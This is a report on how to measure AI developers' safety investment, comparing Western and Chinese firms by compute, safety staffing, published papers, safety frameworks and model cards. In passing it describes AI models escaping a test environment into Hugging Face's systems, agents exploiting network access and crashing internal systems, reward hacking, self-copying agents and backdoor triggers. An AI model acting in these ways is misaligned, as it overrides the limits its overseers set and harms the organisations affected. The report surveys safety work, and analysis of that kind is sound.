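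Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard definition to help limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Because they worry that companies would relabel such work, they would rather count too much as capability work than too little, much as Anthropic does. They also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. This makes sense for slowing AI down, but it would be a mistake when measuring safety investment, because a lot of safety research needs little computing power.

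Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of running Claude for customers. If all of it had gone to research, and safety's 6% share in the July week was typical, safety research would have used about $540 million in those six months. The true figure must be lower, because serving customers takes a large part of the total. If research took half, safety research would have used about $270 million.

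Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for all its R&D in a full year. Anthropic's safety research alone would have used more than $216 million of computing at an annual rate if research made up more than a fifth of the company's computing and infrastructure spending. The two periods are a year or more apart, and Z.ai has probably grown since. Still, it is hard to find plausible assumptions under which Z.ai puts nearly as much computing power into safety as Anthropic does.

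In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI built the system after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The extra cost would be 5% of OpenAI's original total computing cost if the system covered a quarter of its computing, and 2% if it covered a tenth. Comparing OpenAI's percentage with Anthropic's 6% would not show which company does more, because OpenAI's is for monitoring AI systems at work and Anthropic's is for research.

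OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. It put its largest planned training run on hold too. These steps probably cost a considerable amount, but OpenAI cannot easily express that cost as a percentage.

The monitoring figure is unrelated to OpenAI's better-known 20% pledge. In July 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. This was a fixed amount, not a share of future computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date, the pledge amounted to 20 units, or 5 a year. Once the company was using 1,000 units a year, meeting the pledge in full would have taken only 0.5% of them.

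OpenAI probably did not meet even this commitment while the team meant to use the computing power existed. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Leike gave no figures, and later safety work elsewhere in the company might count towards the pledge, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI eventually delivered.

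The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment is also a promise, so it is weak evidence of current safety investment until the foundation discloses how much it has paid out and for what.

### What developers said about their staff

The Future of Life Institute has asked developers nearly the same staffing question in three surveys for its AI Safety Index. In summer 2025, it asked about teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research", such as work on detecting deception or testing for dangerous capabilities. It asked companies for the approximate number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time employees count as one. It told them to include only researchers and research engineers, and to count each person once, under their main team.

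The published responses came from three companies. Zhipu declined to answer because it considered the matter confidential. xAI listed three people who combined forward-looking research with improvements to its models, and one who worked on immediate product safety. OpenAI said it had multiple teams working on safety, alignment, evaluations, trustworthiness and governance, but gave no number.

In the winter 2025 survey, Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people across three teams. In the summer 2026 survey, it reported "10+" people in a single Safety Center. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams in that survey but again gave no numbers.

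Z.ai may have cut its safety staff by half in the months after its listing, but there are more ordinary explanations for its two answers. "10+" could mean 12 people or 25, so the answers do not strictly contradict each other. The company may have merged two of its three teams into departments that train or sell models, where the same people could be doing the same work under another name. Or whoever filled in the later form may have read the question more strictly. For example, an engineer who spends 40% of the week on safety might be included in a loose count across three teams, but not in a count that assigns everyone to their main team.

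Z.ai classified the whole Safety Center as immediate product safety, so any forward-looking research by the three earlier teams has stopped, has moved elsewhere or is no longer counted. It is unclear from the answers which of these happened. A survey question asking for the names of teams that had closed since the last edition would help much more than asking for another total.

Zhipu's refusal in summer 2025 is also hard to interpret. ChinaTalk reports that the company had made a preliminary filing for a mainland Chinese listing that April, and companies preparing to sell shares tend to be careful about what they disclose. Zhipu was willing to answer a few months later, which suggests that the number was not especially embarrassing.

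Only two companies therefore gave numbers, the American xAI and the Chinese Z.ai. Z.ai reported 20 to 30 safety staff, at least five times xAI's four, although only xAI had a frontier model. This is decent evidence that some Western developers employ fewer safety staff than some Chinese ones, but it isn't evidence about the typical company on either side. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which probably have the largest safety teams, have not given figures, and neither has any Chinese developer except Z.ai.

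### Headcounts by outsiders

Others have tried to count safety staff without the companies' help. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column from March 2026, Olson (2026) suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson bases this on a self-described rough estimate of how AI companies staff themselves, and finds that investment in safety roles looks negligible compared with the money for making the systems more powerful.

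A large airliner carries perhaps 300 people. That would be under 6% of the staff at Anthropic alone, which had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. As a share of the combined staff of several companies, it would be much smaller. But an estimate of people in safety roles will miss an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and whose job title mentions only training. It could also include policy staff who don't work on models. Olson's airliner image gives an order of magnitude, but it is too rough for comparing companies.

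A September 2025 online analysis of the AI safety field's growth estimates that about 40 people do technical safety work at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These 90 people make up about 15% of the roughly 620 technical safety staff at 68 active organisations, most of which are non-profits, university groups and small companies. An earlier count by the same analyst found about 300 technical staff in 2022.

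The analyst used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. Large companies have no reason to list every researcher online, so their websites are a weak basis for counting staff. The figure of 15 for OpenAI is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it has multiple safety teams. The list also includes one non-profit twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

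The analysis is even less useful for China. It includes none of the five Chinese developers, and its only Chinese entry on the technical side is a research group of about ten people at Peking University. One reader objected that the total was too low and recommended searching Chinese research institutes for missing groups. The same reader argued that the analysis actually measures how many people work at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. A Chinese company whose staff do similar work under the heading of security or content would not be counted, however many people it employed.

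### An estimate for Z.ai

Z.ai is the only developer for which outsiders have both a safety headcount from the company and R&D figures from a prospectus. Multiplying the headcount by an assumed cost per person and dividing by R&D spending gives a rough estimate of the share spent on safety.

Its answers suggest between 10 and 30 people. If each costs the company between $75,000 and $250,000 a year, including salary, benefits and office space, the staff cost between $750,000 and $7.5 million a year. That is between 0.35% and 3.5% of the $216 million that Z.ai spent on outside computing for R&D.

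Both percentages are too high because the $216 million covers only computing, not salaries or other R&D costs. If computing made up 64% of Z.ai's R&D spending, as it seems to have at OpenAI in 2024, the total was about $340 million, which is the figure used in the table. The table's last two rows also include computing used for safety. They assume that Z.ai devotes 6% of its R&D computing to safety, the share Anthropic reported, which would be about $13 million.

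| Assumptions | Safety spending | Share of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at $75,000 | $0.75 million | 0.2% |
| 20 people at $150,000 | $3 million | 0.9% |
| 30 people at $250,000 | $7.5 million | 2.2% |
| 20 people at $150,000, plus computing | $16 million | 4.7% |
| 30 people at $250,000, plus computing | $20.5 million | 6.0% |

The highest estimate is about 27 times the lowest. Headcount and cost per person each change the result by a factor of about three. Including computing has a larger effect, raising the middle estimate from 0.9% to 4.7%, but nobody outside Z.ai knows how much computing its safety team uses. The 6% figure is probably too high for a company that is short of chips and assigns its whole safety team to immediate product safety.

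The headcounts are also from later dates (late 2025 and mid-2026) than the R&D figure, which covers a period ending in June 2025. If Z.ai's R&D spending has doubled since then, the shares for staff alone would be half as large.

Despite these uncertainties, Z.ai spends far less on safety than the third of R&D that Hinton, Bengio, Yao and their co-signatories called for in 2023. To reach a third of its $340 million R&D spending through staff alone, it would need about 450 safety employees, even at the highest assumed cost per employee. Its current spending would reach a third only if safety were defined to include much of its ordinary model training.

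The comparison with OpenAI is less clear. To match the middle estimate of Z.ai's spending on safety staff, 0.9% of R&D, OpenAI would have had to spend about $170 million in 2025. That would pay for about 170 people at an assumed $1 million each, a reasonable figure for a leading AI researcher in San Francisco. OpenAI may well have that many safety staff, but the only outside count is 15, which is very likely too low. If that count were correct, OpenAI would have spent a much smaller share of its R&D on safety staff than Z.ai did.

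OpenAI would still spend more on safety staff, because 15 people at $1 million each would cost twice as much as the highest estimate for Z.ai's safety staff. But much of that difference would come from higher pay in San Francisco. Z.ai's 20 or 30 people could do more hours of safety work for half the money, although they would have far less computing power.

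## Counts of published safety research

Published safety papers are easy to count, even when developers won't disclose how many people work on safety. The counts also include Chinese researchers whom financial filings and staff surveys miss. But they measure output rather than spending, and most Chinese papers on severe risks seem to come from universities and state-backed laboratories, not from the companies that build the leading models.

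To count safety research, a researcher chooses where to look, such as company blogs or preprint archives, where authors post papers before peer review. The researcher then defines safety, classifies each item and assigns it to an organisation. Dividing an organisation's safety papers by everything it published gives a share, which indicates its priorities better than the total does. Each of these choices can change a ranking. For example, ByteDance's count rises if the definition of safety includes watermarking, which puts hidden marks in AI-generated text so that people can identify it.

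### Safety as a share of company research

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure how much of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish is about safety. Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 posts on Anthropic's and 233 papers in DeepMind's index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, but DeepMind's index starts in 2023.

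Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one. For each company, Finke fitted a curve of connected straight segments to estimate how likely a publication was to be about safety at each date.

The share of Anthropic's output devoted to safety fell steadily, while OpenAI's share rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally, and that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023.

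The samples are small, and the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. OpenAI averaged about six posts a year. If three of the six posts in one year were about safety, the probability of a safety post could be from about 15% to 85%. Finke's curves also use data from neighbouring years, which narrows the intervals, but the data are still too sparse to rank the companies precisely.

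The study has no results for any Chinese developer. Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba appear only at the bottom of a ranking that, according to Finke, the AI safety community generally believes. Finke left them out of the count because they don't keep a similarly convenient collection of their publications and because they seemed less important. The study therefore provides no evidence that these three do the least.

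Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* opened, when posted on a discussion forum, with a warning that the link between its measure and real safety effort was dubious. Readers there pointed out that Finke had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries many of the company's safety posts, and Finke agreed to add them in a second version. Anthropic may also have begun to write more about products such as its coding assistant, which would lower safety's share of its publications even if the company did as much safety research as before.

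Counting publications can overstate the share of a company's research that is about safety. Companies rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, so the count misses most of their capability work. Suppose a company runs 100 research projects, ten of them on safety, and publishes eight of the safety projects and eight of the other 90. Safety makes up half of its publications but a tenth of its research. A more thorough search of public sources would not correct this error.

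### Safety papers by developer

The Future of Life Institute reports a raw count of safety papers, not a ratio, so missing capability papers do not affect it. Its 2026 index lists technical work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse of AI or from AI that pursues the wrong goals. The list excludes model cards, capabilities research and papers on hallucinations (a model's false statements).

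| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Western developers wrote 123 of the 127 papers on the list, but 114 of those came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Alibaba has more papers than xAI and Mistral, which have none. The list is good evidence that those three companies publish far more safety research than any Chinese developer, but not that Western developers in general do.

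The trends also differ from Finke's. Anthropic's yearly total of safety publications nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while safety's share of its output fell. DeepMind's total fell from 13 to nine, while its share rose slightly. The totals and shares can both be right because a share also depends on how much else a company publishes. The total is the better measure of whether Anthropic is producing more safety research.

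Safety's share of DeepMind's research depends heavily on which papers are included in the total. DeepMind published 33 of the listed safety papers from 2023 to 2025, about 14% of the 233 papers that Finke found in its index. But as one of Finke's readers objected, DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models. If half of the 233 papers were of that kind, safety papers would make up about 28% of the rest.

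The zeros for Chinese developers are uncertain because the institute's staff may have missed some papers, particularly any in Chinese. Zach Stein-Perlman, who evaluated AI companies through the project AI Lab Watch, compiled the original list up to July 2025. The staff later extended it and added entries for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral.

The Chinese companies also report some safety findings in papers that mainly describe a new model, and a list of safety research could easily leave these papers out. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* finds that such papers report AI agents exploiting network access and sometimes crashing a company's internal systems. In June 2026, just after the institute stopped collecting, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. That October, the research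 group Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing the same problem.

Z.ai's count of zero is easier to explain, because the company classified its whole safety team under immediate product safety. People who build filters and train a model to refuse dangerous requests may do a lot of work without publishing a paper. The assessments that Chinese regulators require also produce test reports rather than conference papers.

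### Chinese research outside the companies

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives a very different impression of Chinese research because it counts papers from the whole country. It covers papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It found an average of nearly 15 a month in the last six months of that period, up from six a month in the seven months before.

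These averages imply about 130 papers in 13 months. The Future of Life Institute lists 61 from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta for 2023 and 2024 combined. The first figure covers all of China, while the second covers four companies, so the difference does not show that China was ahead. Concordia AI's definition is also broader in some respects, since it includes watermarking and the detection of deepfakes (fake but realistic images, audio or video).

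In other respects, the definition is narrow. Concordia AI included only research on frontier models, which it defined mainly as large general-purpose models and AI for scientific research. This left out many papers on smaller models. It also excluded work on protecting AI systems from theft or intrusion, so the ambiguity of *anquan* should not have inflated the total much.

The most common topic was alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Much of the work also studied resistance to attacks, such as prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Earlier tests had concentrated on bias and offensive content, but researchers had begun to test models for power-seeking and for help with chemical or biological weapons. The rules on Chinese chatbots barely address these severe risks, so compliance is unlikely to explain the research.

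Concordia AI found little research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, partly because much of it uses models too small to meet the dataset's criteria. These counts are now more than two years old, so they miss later work. By late 2025, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, was reporting Chinese papers on safer models for designing proteins and on AI agents that copy themselves. Its 2026 update on the companion-app rules also covered new work on interpretability and agent security.

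Concordia AI identified the leading groups by looking at the last two or three authors of each paper, who usually guide the research. A group qualified if one of its members was among those authors on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities such as Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The October 2023 edition listed 13 groups under a lower standard for inclusion.

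Companies did little of this research. The leading groups included teams from ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia, but neither is easy to classify as Chinese or Western. Microsoft is an American company, and Concordia AI notes that the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States.

No published figures split the papers between universities and companies, but the two lists allow a rough estimate of the share from the three Chinese developers that the Future of Life Institute grades. The institute found one safety paper in total from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for 2023 and 2024. Even if it missed nine out of every ten, the three companies would have published about ten papers, or under 8% of Concordia AI's total.

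Many papers have authors from more than one kind of institution, so any split of papers by institution type depends on how credit is assigned. Researchers from Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI, for example, jointly studied how attackers can plant hidden triggers in AI agents. Suppose a company's staff write four papers alone and supply one of the five authors on each of six papers led by university professors. The company has ten papers if every contributor gets full credit, 5.2 if the authors share credit equally, and four if only whoever led the work gets credit.

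### State-backed laboratories and safety institutes

Shanghai AI Laboratory stands out among the state-backed institutions, with about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*. It has a dedicated safety programme but also trains the InternLM family of models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) also trains models, and its safety research has to compete with its other work for resources.

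The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* Counting members' papers as the association's output would therefore include research they would probably have done without it.

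The association's main job is to represent China abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025) found that it did not test frontier models, unlike its British and American counterparts. Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and CAICT did test them, covering everything from content that harms China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, although the quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. Some observers had expected more from the association. In 2024 the Communist Party called for a system to supervise AI safety, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes what followed as more a platform for engaging with other countries than a supervisor.

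The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is a separate organisation and was not on the association's original list of members. It opened in September 2024, too late to be included in Concordia AI's ranking of research groups that spring. Its founding dean, Yi Zeng, is on the panel that grades developers for the Future of Life Institute.

Chinese companies may start to do more safety research themselves. In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced a team for alignment and severe risks and began recruiting ten researchers in China and California. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* cites a state-backed newspaper that called the team the first such division at a Chinese frontier developer. Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models. That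 would be a serious investment, but OpenAI did not keep promises it made to its own safety team, so it is reasonable to wait for evidence that Seed has kept this one.

### Western non-profits and universities

Western safety research also depends heavily on people outside the frontier companies. In the online staff estimate from September 2025, only about 15% of technical safety researchers worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. The estimate probably missed many company employees, but even if the companies employed twice as many as it counted, most researchers would still work elsewhere. Outsiders do safety research in both China and the West, and the bigger differences are in who pays them and how much research the companies add.

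ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety. Independent Chinese organisations have almost no such funding. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, most of which went to established causes such as health and education, compared with $557 billion in the United States. A 2016 Chinese law also requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities.

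Funding sources affect which questions researchers can pursue. A young American can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor any developer considers important. ChinaTalk argues that a Chinese researcher with the same interests has few options beyond an underfunded doctorate or a handful of jobs. State funding can support a lot of research, but it tends to arrive after officials decide a problem matters.

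Western developers also fund some safety research by outsiders. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind distributes $5 million to $15 million a year to outside safety researchers. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that provides funding and mentors, and OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an independent research fund created by the British AI Security Institute. Counts based on authors' institutions credit none of this research to the companies. The sums are small, however. OpenAI's contribution was about 0.04% of its 2025 research and development spending.

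The institute found no mentoring or grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, Mistral or any of the three Chinese developers it grades.

### What a paper is worth

Even a complete list of papers would miss safety research that companies don't publish. Safety researchers at DeepMind told Finke that it was becoming harder to get resources or permission to publish, so a fall in the company's total could reflect stricter approval, less research, or both. Chinese developers also disclose little about their safety tests. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found results for only 31 of 857 models.

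The state sometimes limits what Chinese companies can disclose. According to Colville, Z.ai published a list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model and said that all of them were already public. The company later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases. A researcher who counted only what was on Z.ai's website would have recorded a fall in output even though the work had not changed.

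A company's publications can also overstate its effort, because they help it recruit researchers and reassure customers. In 2025 Alibaba published a report on its alignment work, its attempts to break its own models and its content screening, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The report is useful disclosure, but it also advertises a company that sells cloud services. Finke's method might count such a report as safety research because of its title, though it may contain no new research.

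Counts also give the same weight to a short blog post and a project that took years. Finke considered this the study's biggest fault and suggested weighting each paper by its number of authors. That could reverse a ranking. A company with 20 papers by three authors each would rank below one with eight papers by 15 authors each, since the weighted totals would be 60 and 120. But a long author list may include people who did very little.

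Concordia AI tried to judge quality by checking whether the leading groups' senior researchers had won conference awards or ranked among the most cited scientists in their fields. Eight of the 11 groups had at least one such researcher. Concordia AI admits that these measures are incomplete and out of date. They also reflect a researcher's whole career, which may have had little to do with safety. One of Finke's readers argued that no company's safety work could prevent the catastrophe that the companies risk causing, a claim that counting papers cannot confirm or refute.

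A developer can also use safety research that it did not pay for. For example, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and a Chinese institute proposed improving Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model to follow written principles, by adding a library of safety guidelines. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, included a ByteDance paper on making models forget dangerous or unwanted material in its list of the best safety papers of 2023. Alibaba's paper count would not rise if it applied all 46 of Anthropic's papers to Qwen, and Anthropic's count includes its papers whether or not it uses their methods in Claude.

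Chinese developers also help safety researchers by releasing their models publicly, which paper counts don't measure. Anyone can study the inner workings of Alibaba's Qwen models or retrain them for an experiment, and DeepSeek has released copies of its models from partway through training. Anthropic gives comparable access to Claude to very few testing partners. Chinese companies probably release their models mainly to win users, so the benefit to safety research is real but requires little extra investment.

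## Safety frameworks and evaluations published by developers

Safety frameworks and model cards cover a developer's own models, whereas safety papers may cover anyone's. A company reports its safety test results in the model card that accompanies a new model. If it also publishes a framework, outsiders can compare those results with the promises in the framework. Most large American developers publish both, while the leading Chinese developers have no published frameworks.

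### What a safety framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that companies have published. These frameworks cover how a company will test its models for severe risks and how it will reduce those risks through information security, safeguards on use and internal accountability. The company usually chooses a few risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and sets a threshold for each, which is the level of capability at which a model would make that risk much worse. If a new model crosses a threshold, the company has to guard the model's weights more closely against theft, restrict what users can do with the model, or both.

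OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems largely by itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach this level. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and released the model. Outsiders can follow the steps from threshold to test to safeguard, but OpenAI itself decided whether the safeguards were good enough. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to end its leaders' power to overrule the internal group that advises on such decisions.

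Many thresholds are also vague. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards for any model that "significantly" helps beginners make a pathogen. If 10% of beginners in a trial succeeded without the model and 18% succeeded with it, the company could argue either that the model had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't. If the threshold were a doubling of the success rate, the model would clearly fall just short. The institute's reviewers found that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model, so crossing one need not affect the release. Several leading companies have also weakened their promises to pause development.

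Writing a safety framework costs little, but the testing, security and delays it requires can cost a great deal. A framework is therefore decent evidence of safety investment only if it is strict and the company follows it.

### The Seoul commitments

Most existing frameworks date from after May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently, according to the UK government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea.

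Sources disagree about how many Chinese companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments because the list grew. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted only Zhipu (now Z.ai) in January 2025, which was correct at the time. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) names them as Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Three of the 20 signatories are therefore Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not signed.

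By December 2025, METR had found frameworks from 12 companies, all of them signatories.

| Signatory's home country | Signed | Had published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| France | 1 | 0 |
| Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates | 5 | 3 |

The Chinese signatories did worse than the American ones, although three companies are too few to show much about a country. Mistral, the French signatory, did no better. It has signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a framework. AI Frontiers calls the signatories' overall record patchy.

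A developer may publish a safety framework without putting much of it into practice. For the winter 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded how far each company had implemented its framework. Anthropic and xAI reported that they had substantially implemented theirs, while OpenAI reported that implementation was still in progress. Six months later, the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. OpenAI may only have applied a stricter standard to itself, so these ratings are no use for ranking companies.

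In the summer 2025 survey, Zhipu (Z.ai) told the Future of Life Institute that it had published its framework and was implementing it, although the form had another option for companies with no published framework. But METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had named Zhipu among the signatories that had yet to publish, and METR's December 2025 count did not include it either. The institute's summer 2026 edition also records that Z.ai has no published framework.

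The company may have been thinking of an internal policy or of the documents it files with Chinese regulators. Anyone could have checked this answer by looking for the framework. The answer is a reason for caution about Z.ai's other survey answers, most of which outsiders cannot check.

### The Chinese industry's own commitments

Chinese companies have made safety promises at home too. In December 2024, an industry alliance run by CAICT, the government think tank that also tests models, released a set of commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, also lists Baidu and Huawei.

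AI Frontiers finds that these commitments closely mirror those made in Seoul, and the two sets do cover similar subjects. The updated version from July 2025, reprinted in full by Secrss (2025), commits companies to appoint someone responsible for AI safety, set up specialist teams, attack their own models in search of weaknesses before each release, protect their data and computer systems, and tell the public about their models' limitations. Signatories must also take safety measures when they release a model openly, which goes beyond what many Western companies promise.

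The Chinese commitments leave out the two Seoul promises that are hardest to keep. Companies commit to setting "realistic" baselines for risk, but they do not commit to publishing them or to withholding a model that is too dangerous. The tests described for large models cover reasoning and reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law. A company could reasonably claim to have complied if it kept a private baseline, checked that its chatbot gives sound legal advice and published a page on the model's limitations. Full compliance with the Chinese commitments would therefore be weaker evidence of work on severe risks than partial compliance with the Seoul ones.

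The July 2025 update moved slightly towards frontier safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the update added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations and another on international cooperation. However, the update did not define the frontier risks it referred to, and it dropped an earlier mention of AI agents and robots.

AI Frontiers considers DeepSeek's absence from this second round conspicuous. A reader who commented on the newsletter version of the article called this highly misleading, saying that there was no second round to sign, only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had disclosed that same month how it was carrying out the original promises. Concordia AI's description fits the reader's account better. It says five companies, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, joined the original 17, and gives no sign that the earlier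 signatories had to sign again. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it has backed away from its commitments.

It is harder to find out whether DeepSeek or any other signatory has kept its commitments. CAICT set up a website summarizing 43 practices that companies use to meet the commitments, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to show much about any single company.

### A framework without a company

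In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed safety framework in July 2025 to guide companies that build general-purpose models. Neither organization is a major developer. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, deception by AI systems, uncontrolled self-improvement, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each risk, it sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross.

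The framework bases each risk assessment on where a company deploys the model, who or what might cause harm, and which capability would make the harm possible. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws poses little danger on an isolated network with a dozen vetted users, but much more as a free download, because criminals can use it without supervision. This approach suits Chinese developers because they release most of their best models openly.

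A year later, none of the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had publicly adopted this framework or published one of their own. They could have adopted it with little effort, so a lack of expertise is a poor explanation. A more likely explanation is that nobody requires them to have a framework, and that a public red line would oblige them to run expensive tests and perhaps hold back a model. This would fit the Asia Society's finding that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance.

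### What developers report about their models

A model card can list many dangerous-capability evaluations and still reveal little, because the results depend on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. A tester who allows one attempt will probably report that the model can't do it. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The 89% figure is more relevant to the risk because a real attacker can keep trying.

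Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will fail a biology test even if it is able to answer the questions. Testers can avoid this by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is not trained to refuse. They can also train the model on dangerous tasks, as a determined attacker could do with open weights.

In the summer 2025 survey, OpenAI said that it tested helpful-only versions of its models but did not train them on dangerous tasks, because it did not release the models' weights. Zhipu said that it had trained its latest flagship on biological, chemical, cyber-offence and persuasion tasks before release. It also added its own category, "political", which suggests that it ran content safety and frontier safety tests together. If the answer is accurate, Zhipu tested more aggressively than OpenAI and had more reason to. But the survey includes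 no test results, and Zhipu's answer about its framework on the same form casts some doubt on this one.

The table compares what two American and two Chinese developers have disclosed. The entries for the American developers and Z.ai mainly cover models from August and September 2026. DeepSeek's entry covers R1, a much older model, because DeepSeek disclosed unusually detailed safety results for it.

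| | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Z.ai: GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek: R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Several severe risks, including misalignment | Several severe risks, judged against published thresholds | Cyber risk before release of the weights; no published thresholds | Mainly whether the model complies with harmful requests |
| Drawing out abilities | Strong in earlier models, according to outside reviewers | Helpful-only versions, according to its 2025 survey answer | Training on dangerous tasks, according to its 2025 survey answer for an earlier model | Attempts to trick the model into dropping its refusals |
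| External testing | METR, among others | Several outside groups | Selected security partners | Peer reviewers read the results but did not run the tests |
| Main result | Alignment risk rated "low", up from "very low" | "Critical" for cyber capabilities | More than 2,400 software flaws found by GLM models | Moderate safety, similar to an OpenAI model from May 2024 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The card also reports that Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk that the model pursues the wrong goals, which a company that wrote model cards purely as advertising would probably have left out.

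OpenAI (2026) kept revising its GPT-6 Astra card after the release. On 22 September it added results from updated tests of whether the model behaves as intended, and a week later it added an appendix on Dots, its always-on agents. These revisions make comparisons harder because the same card may contain different results from one week to the next. They are also useful, since a company that finds a problem after releasing a closed model can still tighten the safeguards.

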